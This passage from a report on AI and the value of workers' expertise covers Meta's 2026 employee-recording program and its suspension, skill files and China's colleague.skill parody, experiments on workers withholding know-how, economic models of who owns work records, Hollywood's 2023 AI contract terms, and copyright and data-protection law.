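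They found no sign of this in their data. Agents who received a later version of the assistant gained as much in their first month as those who received an earlier one. But the rollout lasted only a few months, and many agents were still writing every reply without the assistant.

The assistant makes no suggestions on unfamiliar topics, which also gives some protection. When the company releases a new product, agents have to work out the first answers themselves, and those answers become new examples for the model. The greater danger is a familiar question whose right answer has changed, perhaps because of a new tax rule. The model has many examples of the old answer and will keep suggesting it until enough agents notice and write something else. Experienced agents are the most likely to notice, but they increasingly accept the assistant's suggestions, even though they have the least to gain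 from it.

### Two views of what happens to the value of expertise

Even if novices really learned, the best agents' expertise may be worth less, because more people now have it. Economists disagree about when a tool has this effect and how to judge it.

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation can raise or lower the value of workers' expertise depending on which tasks it removes. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks. If software takes over the hardest tasks, people with less expertise can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise.

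Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their real wages rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their job, pricing and record-keeping, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their employment rose by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using the rarity of the words in a task's description to measure how much expertise it takes. They acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have fallen because each clerk got more done and employers needed fewer of them.

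The support assistant helped with diagnosing problems and wording replies, the expert parts of an agent's job. If it takes over those tasks, the theory predicts that more people will be able to do the job and that it will pay less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on wages or hiring. They calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with about 12 percent fewer working hours, so employment could also fall unless customers started asking for more help.

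In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) ask a different question, whether a technology creates a need for expertise that nobody had needed before. They divide technologies into five categories:

| Category | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could go either way |
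| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could go either way |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises |
| Expertise-leveling | A clip-on sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already doing the work |

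Only technologies that create new tasks count as clearly "pro-worker" in this scheme. The support assistant fits best under expertise-leveling, because it helped novices do what better agents could already do. Autor and Thompson are more neutral, and write that it is neither good nor bad in itself for an occupation to become more exclusive or more accessible.

Leveling is hard to distinguish from creating new tasks in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues classify a tool from the electrical company Schneider Electric that helps technicians find faults as pro-worker, because they expect technicians to take on repairs that used to be beyond them. The support agents, by contrast, mostly got faster at questions they were already answering. But the Schneider tool also draws on cases that experienced workers documented, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it may increase competition between junior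 and senior technicians. They have no wage data to confirm that taking on new repairs raises anyone's pay.

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson ask whether working with an assistant is only a stage on the way to full automation. For a short time, a human and a computer together played better chess than either alone, but eventually the computers no longer gained anything from a human partner. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied ran on GPT-3, and current models are far more capable, so its benefits for novices may already be a poor guide to what companies will do next.

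One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centers already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This is a new task for skilled agents, and it would give them a direct part in setting the standard that others follow.

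## Recording employees at Meta and building replicas of staff in China

The support company trained its assistant on chats it already had. In April 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set out to create new records of its employees' work by installing software on their computers, in a program called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Employees heard about the program at the start, and many tried to stop it or avoid taking part.

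### What Meta wanted to record

Meta planned to use software to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of its employees in the United States, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A research scientist announced the plan on April 21 in an internal channel for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that builds the company's AI models. The software would run in work-related apps and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen. According to internal documents described in The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, it would cover more than 200 apps and sites and might capture data including email contents, chat messages, browsing history and code changes.

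The announcement said that Meta's models still had trouble with ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Recordings like these suit the kind of training described earlier for the brewery. The situation *x* is what the employee sees on the screen, and *y* is the next click or keystroke. An employee who has to pick Norway from a long list of countries may press N to jump to the right part of the list. Few people would think to write that down, but a model could learn it from enough recordings.

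Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in a separate memo that agents would eventually "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. At a company meeting on April 30, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things". In leaked remarks reported by Common Dreams, he said he expected that having Meta's engineers build tools and solve tasks would improve its models' coding faster than competitors could, because they did not have thousands of engineers that strong.

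The recording software was better at capturing how to use a menu, which almost any office worker can demonstrate, than how to find an obscure fault, which takes a good engineer. A keystroke log records that an engineer deleted one line of code and wrote another, but the reason may be in a conversation away from the computer. General Electric's record-playback tapes had the same limitation. Meta's recordings could have captured some of the reasons, since they might include the engineer's messages to colleagues, but those messages were what employees least wanted the company to collect.

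Bosworth also wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better the next time. Records of these corrections are more useful to a developer than records of routine work, because each one shows where the agent went wrong and what a person did instead. If this worked, employees who supervised the agents would also be training them to need less supervision.

That prospect worried employees, because in the same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company would use the recordings only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He said there were safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not explain what that covered.

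### The petition and the 30-minute pause

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Bosworth's replies to employees who asked how to keep private information out of the recordings. Bosworth told them that Gmail was "an approved context", so anyone with concerns should perhaps not check personal email on a work computer. When someone asked about opting out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

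This policy was common, though Meta stated it unusually bluntly. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90 percent of U.S. firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and three-quarters said they collected data this way. Of the firms that collected data, 90 percent did not let workers opt out.

Meta did not install the software on employees' computers in Europe, because privacy and labor laws are stricter there. But the software could still capture messages that colleagues abroad sent to employees in the United States.

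In the petition, employees demanded that Meta not collect "computer-use" data to train AI models. According to the copy that forum user zeroonetwothree shared as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they had asked which privacy reviews the company had done but had not received a completed one. Bosworth had told them that the project had passed a review. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that employees put up flyers for the petition in at least five U.S. offices on May 12. About 1,500 people had signed by the start of June, and the total eventually passed 1,800.

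Meta had about 78,000 employees at the time of the April meeting, so the signers were just over 2 percent of the workforce. This understates the opposition, because only employees in the United States had the software, and signing a protest during layoffs takes some courage. The signatures also don't show how many people wanted to protect their expertise, because employees had different objections. Employees worried that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some complained that it drained their batteries and used up their home internet allowance. Others feared that they were training their replacements.

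The software needed employees' consent to run, and heise online's *After protests* reports that some repeatedly ignored the request, while others found ways to switch it off in their device settings.

In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced in a memo that employees could now pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time, after which it would restart automatically. They could also apply for a full exemption if they handled sensitive material, had limited bandwidth at home, or worked in the field without reliable power. In the memo, quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026), Kasriel defended the original privacy protections but acknowledged concerns about personal data, battery life and "wanting more control over when capturing happens".

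Meta also said it would store summaries of some activity instead of the exact words people typed. This protects privacy but makes the training data somewhat less useful, because a summary such as "replied to a customer's complaint" leaves out what made the reply good.

The petition's supporters were not satisfied. They demanded that Meta scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

Bosworth later gave a technical reason for letting more people opt out. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*, Bosworth said the program had been collecting too much similar data and that "variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing." This is sound as a point about training. If a thousand employees choose from the same menu in the same way, their recordings give that example more weight but add no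 new situations. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the June changes, since Kasriel's memo had attributed them to employees' complaints.

If Bosworth is right about variety, employees had more influence over the data than you would guess from the number of signatures. Meta would lose little if a few hundred people stopped recording their routine work, but it could lose a lot if they paused the software for anything unusual, which the June changes made easy. An employee handling a dispute between two colleagues or an unannounced security fault had good reason to pause the recording, and such work often takes the most judgment.

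### The exposure in June

On June 18 Meta discovered that employees across the company could open data collected by the program. Kasriel said staff dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix did not hold, and the company had to restrict access further (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*). According to a security notice on June 22, the exposure covered employee data in 45,000 database tables. The tables contained "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to documents that WIRED saw and described in *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

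Meta suspended the program that day, but the software was still collecting data from some employees that afternoon, a source told Reuters. The company rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most serious) to 5, Quartz (2026) reports. A spokesperson said there was "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly looked at the data.

Bosworth said that nobody outside the company had broken in, and that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put a processed version of it in the wrong place. Employees had been told that only a few people could see the recordings, and for a time that was untrue. Those who had warned about the program were therefore right about one of its risks, even if nobody misused the data.

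The exposed tables included performance data, but this could have come from documents open on someone's screen, so the incident doesn't show that Meta broke its promise about performance reviews. Employees had no way to find out whether it had, because they couldn't see the recordings or how the company used them.

### Whether the recordings trained a model

At a company meeting on July 2, Bosworth said that a review of the incident indicated that no employee data had been included in AI training. He said that if the program came back, it would be opt-in, and people who were comfortable with it could contribute to "this kind of great human survey". Reuters reported this in an article carried by Euronext, and ICT Business' *Zuckerberg Not Satisfied with Current AI Gains* gives a similar account.

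Bosworth's statement came from a review of the security incident, so it may cover only the data involved in that incident and not everything the program had collected since April. The researcher who misplaced the recordings was working with a processed version, so somebody had begun to use them. Researchers can prepare data for training without ever training on it. They can also use it to test a model, which would not count as training but would still help them improve the model. Bosworth's April memo had mentioned building up both data and "evals", meaning tests of what a model can do.

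By mid-September Meta still had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained a model on any of it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The program was still suspended but not permanently canceled. Bosworth's statement is the best evidence that Meta did not train a model on the recordings, but it is a brief remark by the executive responsible for the program, and outsiders cannot check it. They also don't know what Meta will do with the recordings it already has. If Meta does train a model on them, an employee who objects would find it very hard to have their contribution removed, because training would have blended it with everyone else's.

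An opt-in program would address the complaint about consent, but volunteers may differ from other employees in what they do and how well they do it. If the people with the most unusual knowledge are also the most reluctant to share it, Meta would get little of the variety Bosworth wanted, even with plenty of recordings.

### Skill files and colleague.skill

Meta's software recorded people without asking them to explain anything. A skill file depends more on explanation. It is a reusable package of instructions, tools and examples that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of work. The main part is usually a text document that gives the skill's name, a short description of when to use it, and then the instructions. The package may also include reference documents, examples of finished work and small programs the agent can run. To save space, an agent typically reads only each skill's name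 and description at first, then opens the full instructions when a task seems to match.

People can read a skill file, dispute a line and change it, as they could with the rule bases of the 1980s. But a skill file can be much shorter, because the language model that uses it already contains a great deal of general knowledge. PUFF's engineers had to spell out every condition under which the program should flag possible emphysema. The writer of a skill file can leave out whatever the model already covers and concentrate on local knowledge, such as which customer needs a phone call before any change, or which server must not restart at midnight.

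In China, a parody project called colleague.skill offered to turn a coworker into a skill file. An AI system would take the colleague's messages and documents and produce a file meant to work and sound like that person. The idea is plausible enough for the joke to work because most of what office workers tell one another at work is already stored as text on company servers. As a parody, the project is better evidence of what tech workers were worried about than of what their employers were doing.

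A pseudonymous engineer at Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, said he spent a week building an AI replacement for himself. His account is the only source for this, including how long the work took. At most, it shows that an engineer could find such a project worth a week's effort. It is not reliable evidence of how many Chinese companies ask for such replacements, or of whether his could do the job.

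The parody also prompted a countermeasure, an "anti-distillation" tool. (Distillation usually means training one AI model on the outputs of another, but here it means extracting a person's know-how.) The tool replaced the precise rules in a skill file with vague ones, so that the file still looked complete but no longer contained anything useful. As an invented example, an engineer's file might say, "Never restart the payment server between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., because the bank is settling accounts." The tool might change that to "Choose a suitable time before restarting important servers."

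The second sentence isn't false, and a manager who has never run the payment server might well approve it. An agent could follow it on most days without causing trouble, because most times are suitable. A careful manager or another AI system could notice that the file is vague and ask for specific times, but neither could supply them without knowing about the bank. The engineer could also reply that the right time depends on the circumstances, as tacit knowledge often does.

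Workers in Taylor's day sometimes protected themselves by holding back output, which a foreman with a stopwatch might detect. An engineer who empties a skill file can still do the job as well as before, so the employer loses only the explanation of how it is done.

### An experiment on withholding

The Chinese tool and the ignored consent requests at Meta show that some workers withhold know-how, but not how many would or why. Cullen, Li and Li, who wrote *Labor as Capital*, tried to find out with an experiment on American workers.

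In a draft from September 2025, the economists surveyed 1,039 employed people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Most said they had know-how that their employer's documents and training materials did not cover. More than 80 percent said they had "some" or "a lot" of such knowledge about dealing with clients and managing projects.

The economists then showed each participant one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both showed AI models doing office work, such as writing to customers and drafting presentations, but only one explained that companies can train these models on data from monitoring their employees. Since both groups saw what AI could do, any difference in their answers should come from learning about the training data rather than from a general fear of AI.

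Participants who had learned about it were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or avoid documenting their work, but the effects on sharing were small. Among participants who had work-related information in personal email, private chats or their own history of AI prompts, those who had seen the video about training were about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with an employer who asked.

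Many participants earned extra money from surveys, so the economists also asked whether they could use a participant's answers to train an AI system that fills in surveys. Such a system might one day compete for the same work. People who had seen the video about training were less willing to agree, and they wanted more money to take a longer survey designed for building such a system. These questions are closer to a real decision than a question about a hypothetical employer, because participants were being asked for data they had just produced.

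Participants also said whether they would accept lower pay in exchange for protections. People who had seen the video about training were 10 percent more likely to accept a pay cut for a rule against monitoring individual work or storing data about it. They were only 3 percent more likely to accept one for a rule against AI that automates their core tasks. The difference makes sense because both groups had seen what AI could do, but only the group that saw this video had learned that monitoring supplies the training data.

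The experiment does not show how often people would withhold know-how at work. Much of the evidence is what people said they would do. Prolific users are also comfortable with online tasks and used to deciding what their answers are worth, so they may react differently from, say, nurses or machinists. They had just watched a video about the subject, and some may have guessed what the economists hoped to find.

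Refusing an employer is also much riskier than refusing a stranger on the internet. An employee who declines to write a handover document may get a bad review, which would tend to make withholding rarer at work than in the experiment. But an employee also has much more to lose than a survey participant by giving away the knowledge that makes them hard to replace. The experiment can't show which pressure is stronger. It does suggest that Meta's employees were not unusual in caring what happens to records of their work.

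### What a system misses when workers withhold

Workers who withhold know-how will probably withhold how they handle exceptions rather than routine work. Routine work goes through company software, so a worker who kept it out of the records would be noticed. Exceptions are easier to hide because fewer people know about them and they are often settled in conversation. Knowing how to handle them is also what makes an experienced worker valuable.

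Suppose a department handles 1,000 requests a month, of which 950 are routine and 50 look routine but need different treatment. The staff let the system record all the routine requests but only five of the exceptions, and they handle the other 45 by phone. The company trains a model on the record, and the model learns to give the routine answer every time.

| | Actual work | Record |
|---|---|---|
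| Routine requests | 950 | 950 |
| Exceptions | 50 | 5 |
| Model's errors | 50 (5 percent) | 5 (about 0.5 percent) |

Developers usually test a model on cases they have kept out of its training data. If they take these from the same record, the test will have the same gap as the training data, so it will show an error rate of about 0.5 percent when the true rate is ten times as high. The company couldn't tell from the results that anything was wrong. Collecting more data won't help if the staff go on leaving out the same cases.

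No one can tell from the record alone what caused the gap. The staff may be protecting their jobs, or they may have paused the recording to protect a customer's privacy. They may not realize that they treat these requests differently, or the exceptions may not have come up yet. An employer who assumes the staff are withholding knowledge may monitor them more closely, which doesn't help capture what they can't express and gives them another reason to hide the rest.

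Withholding does less damage where a company can check results without its workers' help, as with code that must pass an automatic test. One worker's silence may also make little difference if a colleague has recorded the same exception. This is one reason economists who model withholding, including Cullen and colleagues, care whether workers control their records individually or as a group.

A company can also discover its model's mistakes by using it. R1's users at DEC found its gaps this way, because a computer with a missing cable obviously doesn't work. In other jobs, mistakes take longer to appear. A customer who should have received a call before a change may say nothing and leave when the contract ends. The employee who would have made the call could explain what went wrong, if they still work there and have a reason to.

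## Ownership of work records in economic models, union contracts and law

Employees who can explain a model's mistakes have little reason to do so if this only makes the model a better substitute for them. Owning the records of their work could give them a reason, because they could charge a company for training on those records or refuse to allow it. Economists have recently modeled how different kinds of ownership would affect workers' pay, and Hollywood's unions have bargained over some of the same questions. Most other workers have no contract that covers these questions, and the law gives them few rights over the records.

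### Two workers and one AI system

Cullen and colleagues, who ran the experiment on withholding, also built a mathematical model of workers' pay. In the model, a firm employs several workers for two periods. During the first, it records what they do and trains an AI system on the records. Before the second, it renegotiates each worker's pay.

The more a firm would lose without a worker, the more that worker can get in these negotiations. Suppose a firm has two workers who each produce 10, and each worker gets half of what the firm gains by employing them. Without AI, an empty post produces nothing, so each worker adds 10 and earns 5.

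Now suppose an AI system can produce 6 in an empty post, either alone or with a less skilled person using it. Each worker adds only 4 and earns 2. In general, if the firm owns the records, the second-period wage is

w = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

Here θ is the worker's output, α is the AI system's output in an unfilled job, and γ is the worker's share of the gain, which is one-half.

The AI system in this example lowers both workers' pay just by being available. It never does any work, because the workers keep their jobs and produce more than it could. Acemoglu and colleagues think the chance to lower pay gives real firms an incentive to automate. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and they argue that shareholders and managers can gain from such automation even if productivity falls.

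If each worker owned their own records, the firm would need permission to use them. But each worker would still earn 2 if both did the job in much the same way, because either one's records would be enough to train the system. If the firm couldn't agree with one worker, it could still use the other's records, and the AI system would still produce 6.

The workers do better if they own the records jointly and bargain together. If bargaining fails, the firm has no workers, no records and no AI system. The workers therefore add 20 together, and they receive 10, or 5 each.

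| Who owns the records | Wage if AI produces 6 | Wage if AI produces 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no recording, no AI) | 5 | 5 |
| The firm | 2 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 2 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 5 | 6 |

An AI system that produces 12 in each post is better than either worker, so the firm uses it in both and produces 24. A worker who bargains alone then adds nothing to the firm's output. Workers who bargain together can still deny the firm the system, so they get half of the 24, which they earn from their records rather than their labor.

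Cullen and colleagues call the problem with separate ownership a competition externality. A worker who sells records makes it easier for the firm to do without a colleague, but has no reason to take that into account. Separate ownership does remove the motive for withholding, because better records can only raise the price a worker gets for them. It was also the most popular policy in the survey, favored by 64 to 70 percent of the participants asked about it, depending on which figure in the draft is used, compared with 46 percent for joint ownership.

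The table shows only second-period wages. With only two workers who own their records separately, the firm would pay extra in the first period to hire both, because having two similar sets of records lets it pay both workers less later. If the AI system produces 6 and both periods count equally, each worker would earn 6.5 in the first period and 2 in the second, or 8.5 in total, compared with 10 without AI. With three or more workers, the firm would not pay this extra, since leaving one out would not make anyone else's records scarce.

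### What the model assumes

The result for separate ownership depends on how similar the workers' records are. Support agents who answer the same payroll question all day probably come close to the example, but an engineer who is the only person who knows why a server must not restart at midnight does not. If only one worker's records could train the system that produces 6, that worker would earn 5 even when bargaining alone, and the other would earn 2.

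Cullen and colleagues also assume that the firm cannot promise second-period pay in advance. The firm also cannot write a contract that requires particular know-how, because it doesn't know what the workers know. In the model, the workers have no better job to go to, and the firm keeps employing them even when the AI system outperforms them. The model is therefore about pay and cannot show how many people would lose their jobs.

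The union in the model seeks the largest possible total gain for its members, who don't disagree over how to divide it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the records of more and less skilled workers can differ greatly in value, which could cause serious friction. At the software company with the support assistant, top agents might have wanted more than an equal share, while novices, who gained most from the assistant, might have wanted to license the chats cheaply. The union also has to control every usable source of records. If the firm can buy similar records from another company, or a model that can already do the job, it loses little when its own workers refuse to license theirs.

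When the firm owns the records, whether a worker gains by hiding know-how depends on what colleagues do. If a colleague has already recorded everything the system needs, hiding the same know-how takes effort without protecting the worker's wage. If the colleague hides everything, hiding it too keeps the worker's second-period wage at 5 instead of 2. Hiding can therefore spread through a workplace or die out. If hiding takes no effort, everybody hides everything, and both the firm and the workers end up worse off than if nobody had recorded anything. The firm would then gain by promising not to train on the records, if the workers believed the promise.

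There is now better evidence that people would give up money to keep their data. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes a March 2026 version of the study, in which 971 survey takers could sell their past answers for a $10 bonus. Of those who had learned how companies train AI on such data, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. But the prediction that everyone could lose also depends on the model's assumption that know-how a worker hides from the system produces nothing for the firm.

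### Paying a worker to train a replacement

A support agent who settles a difficult case by phone helps the customer but hides the solution from the system. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) calls this obstruction and builds its model around it. The paper cites a recent survey by Cullen and colleagues in which 91 percent of workers named at least one way they could limit what their employer records, most often through ordinary choices about how to communicate and what to write down.

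Gans and Landry start from a 1984 theory by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz about why firms pay more than it takes to fill a job. An employer can't watch everyone all the time, so it pays enough that workers are afraid to lose their jobs. A worker's rent, V, is how much better off the worker is with the job than without it.

Suppose effort costs the worker *c* a month, and the firm catches shirkers at a rate of λ a month and dismisses them. A shirker saves *c* but risks losing V at the rate λ. The worker will make the effort if

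c ≤ λV, so V must be at least c/λ

With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, a shirker lasts two months on average, and the rent has to be 2.

Now let the worker's effort also train an AI system, which finishes learning at a rate of μ a month and then takes over the job. Gans and Landry assume that a shirker teaches the system nothing and so runs no risk of being replaced by it. Making an effort now has a second cost, the risk of losing V at the rate μ. The condition becomes

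c + μV ≤ λV, so V must be at least c/(λ − μ)

With μ = 0.25, training takes four months on average and the rent rises from 2 to 4. Dismissal has become a weaker threat because a worker who does everything right will lose the job too, so the firm has to make the job more valuable while it lasts. The wage must cover the effort, a return on the rent and the risk of losing it. If *r* is the rate at which the worker discounts future income, this comes to

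w = c + (r + μ)V = c(λ + r)/(λ − μ)

In this example the wage doubles whatever the value of *r*, so the worker the firm still employs is better off than if nobody had built the AI system.

The rent grows quickly as μ approaches λ, so a firm may choose to train more slowly than it could. The possibility of obstruction separately limits the pace of training, even though no worker in the model actually obstructs. Cooperating and obstructing take the same effort, so the worker cooperates only if finishing the training is no more likely to end the job than getting caught obstructing. If the firm detects obstruction at a rate of 0.1 a month, the worker won't cooperate with training that finishes at a higher rate.

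In the model, a system that learns slowly can create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because the firm also gets a trained system. If the system learns quickly, the firm may decide that the higher wage isn't worth paying and hire nobody. The job is then lost without being automated, because the system has no worker to learn from.

### A bonus on completion

The firm can avoid the higher wage by promising a bonus, B, when the training is complete. Finishing then costs the worker only the difference between the rent and the bonus:

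c + μ(V − B) ≤ λV

If the bonus B equals c/λ, the original rent is enough again. In the example, the worker loses a job worth 2 but receives a bonus of 2, so the condition is 1 + 0.25 × 0 ≤ 0.5 × 2, which holds with equality. The firm can pay the old wage and train the system as fast as the technology allows.

This arrangement is efficient, but it only compensates the worker for the lost job and removes the gain that the higher wage would have provided. The worker in this model would prefer a rent of 4 and no bonus.

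The promise is also hard to believe, because the bonus is due when the firm no longer needs the worker. As Gans and Landry point out, the firm gains by denying that this worker's cooperation completed the system. It could also lay the worker off a month early, or call the system unfinished, which would be easy to defend because companies keep retraining their models. The operators at General Electric's Lynn plant had a similar complaint. A contract could tie the bonus to a test conducted by an outsider, but someone would have to write a test that accurately represented the job.

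The worker gains only if their own cooperation is what ends the job. If colleagues will train the system anyway, a worker who shirks will lose the job to it as soon as one who works hard. The cost μV then appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, and the rent falls back to c/λ. The firm may still have to raise the wage to make up for the shorter job, but the worker is no better off than without AI. Meta, with thousands of employees to record, was closer to this case than to the one-worker model.

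### Why the two models disagree about wages

Cullen and colleagues predict that AI trained on workers' records lowers wages if the firm owns the records, while Gans and Landry predict that wages rise. The two predictions concern wages set at different times. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the wage that falls is negotiated after the system has learned, when the firm has an alternative to the worker. In Gans and Landry's model, the firm sets pay when it hires the worker, before the system can do anything, and must set it high enough to keep the worker from shirking.

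Gans and Landry note that both effects could occur in one workplace, with wages rising during training and falling afterwards for those who stay. That seems right in theory, but a firm has to pay the higher training wage only if it needs something from its workers that it can't get otherwise. An employer that already has years of recorded chats can skip that stage and go straight to the lower wage. People hired specifically to teach an AI system are better placed to benefit from Gans and Landry's effect, at least until the system has learned. Neither model is supported by evidence on actual wages.

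### What Hollywood's unions won in 2023

The film and television unions bargain with the major studios as a group, which makes them one of the closest real-world matches for the joint bargaining in Cullen and colleagues' model. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days, and SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, struck for 118. Both unions won contract terms on AI.

The writers' terms mainly concern who counts as the writer and who decides whether to use AI. Under the contract, AI cannot be a writer, and text it generates does not count as source material. A writer who adapts existing material can receive less credit and pay than one who writes something original, so without this rule a studio could reduce both by generating a rough story and hiring a writer to adapt it. Companies also cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell writers if any material they give them was generated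 by AI. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent. These terms protect writers' discretion, but the guild did not win a ban on training AI with their scripts or payment for that training. It only reserved the right to argue that such training violates the contract or the law.

Under the actors' agreement, a studio that wants to scan an actor and generate new scenes with the digital replica must describe the intended use and get the actor's consent. For scenes in the same production, it pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If a studio wants to replace a human with a synthetic performer that doesn't resemble any particular person, it must notify the union and bargain over it.

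Cullen and colleagues describe the actors' agreement as barring studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. That helps actors with recognizable faces, but it does not stop a studio from training a general model on thousands of performances. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) distinguish replicas of an identifiable person, which raise questions of privacy and identity, from capabilities pooled from many people's work, which raise questions about replacement and bargaining power. Actors won much more on replicas than on pooled training.

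In the terms of Cullen and colleagues' model, both unions lacked the right to withdraw all the records if talks failed. A strike withholds future work, but the studio keeps the films and scripts it already has. The contracts were due to expire in mid-2026, so the unions could raise the issue again after three years, but any model trained in the meantime could keep what it had learned.

Hollywood has an older way to share income from recorded work. Writers and actors receive residuals, which are payments for reuse, such as when a network reruns an episode. The studio owns the work, so workers can have a claim on the income from a record without owning it. Reruns are public and easy to count, but a writer has no comparable way to find out that a company has used a script to train an AI system.

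### Work made for hire and records of behavior

Under the United States Copyright Act of 1976, an employer counts as the author of anything an employee creates within the scope of the job, unless they agree otherwise in writing. Lawyers call the result a "work made for hire". The rule gives a company clear ownership of an employee's report, design or computer program.

Recordings of how the employee works fit the rule badly. Cullen and colleagues explain that lawmakers designed it for finished products, at a time when detailed records of behavior were neither valuable nor practical to collect. Copyright protects original expression but not procedures or methods of operation. A log of mouse clicks may contain no authorship, in which case neither side has a copyright to own. Even if it does contain some, copyright does not protect the method that a model could learn from it.

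Employers rarely need copyright in such a log, because it is on their computers and they usually control its use through contracts and company policies. For the same reason, giving employees the copyright would not help them much. A competitor, a colleague or a machine could also still imitate the method without copying protected expression.

Privacy law also gives workers little help in most of the United States. In *Data Rights for Workers*, Kim and Leavitt (2026) find that nearly all recent data protection laws leave workers out because lawmakers had consumers in mind, with California the main exception. They argue that extending these laws to employees would still achieve little, since the laws rely on individual consumers making choices about their own data. If one employee opts out, the employer can use a colleague's records instead, which is the same problem a worker faces when bargaining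 alone.

Many workers accept employer ownership of work products. In Cullen and colleagues' survey, half of the workers shown a video that didn't mention training data agreed that employers should have the right to these, including recordings of how people do their jobs, and 14 percent disagreed. Learning about AI training roughly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, but from only 6 percent.

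### Personal data in Europe and China

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, so it applies to a chat history or keystroke log stored under an employee's name, even on a company computer. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data, must state a purpose and cannot freely reuse the data for a different one. Consent is a weak basis because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. Such rules helped keep Meta's recording software off employees' computers in Europe.

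China's Personal Information Protection Law also covers employees' data. It lets an employer process that data without consent when necessary to manage staff under lawful company rules or a collective contract. It is much less clear whether building an AI replacement for an employee counts as managing staff.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that personal know-how, especially the tacit kind, is hard to define and falls outside both data protection law, which covers personal data, and intellectual property law, which covers authored works. Suppose a company removes every name from a thousand support chats before training a model on them. Anonymization is the standard way to protect privacy and may work for these agents, but it does not protect the value of their expertise, because the model still learns how they calm angry customers.

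Qian and Yu cite reports in the Chinese magazine Caixin that firms have used former employees' chat histories, documents and decision patterns to train AI workers that take over those employees' tasks. They also describe a skill file published shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known adviser on university admissions. Its creator said it had distilled Zhang's way of thinking and speaking from books, interviews and other public material, so it could answer questions in his voice.

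Such replicas also raise the question of who is responsible for their mistakes. People may take a replica's advice as the original person's judgment, although that person usually cannot correct it. Qian and Yu report that a draft Chinese regulation on digital humans divides duties among technology providers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute them. This division could help a user who receives bad advice, but would not by itself give the original person a share of the income or the right to rewrite the file.

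Ordinary labor law may protect workers regardless of who owns the work records. According to *The Displacement Audit*, a newsletter article, a court in Hangzhou ruled in April 2026 that a company could not cut an employee's pay just because AI had taken over the role. The court reportedly applied existing law, under which adopting AI is not the kind of extraordinary event that lets an employer change the terms of a job without the employee's agreement. Such a ruling makes it harder for an employer to use an AI system as a threat in bargaining.

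### Proposals for property in expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. Under the heading "expertise theft", they compare the present situation to the Napster era, when people shared music online without paying and the law took years to catch up. They don't regard all AI training as theft, but they reject the view that people whose work trains a competitor should get nothing. Their best argument is that fewer people will spend years acquiring a skill if a company can copy it for free.

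The legal scholar Ajunwa uses the term "captured capital" for the coercive collection of worker data to automate jobs and eventually displace the people who do them. "Coercive" fairly describes Meta's original no-opt-out policy. The word fits less well when workers knowingly sell their recordings, although those with few alternatives may not have much choice either.

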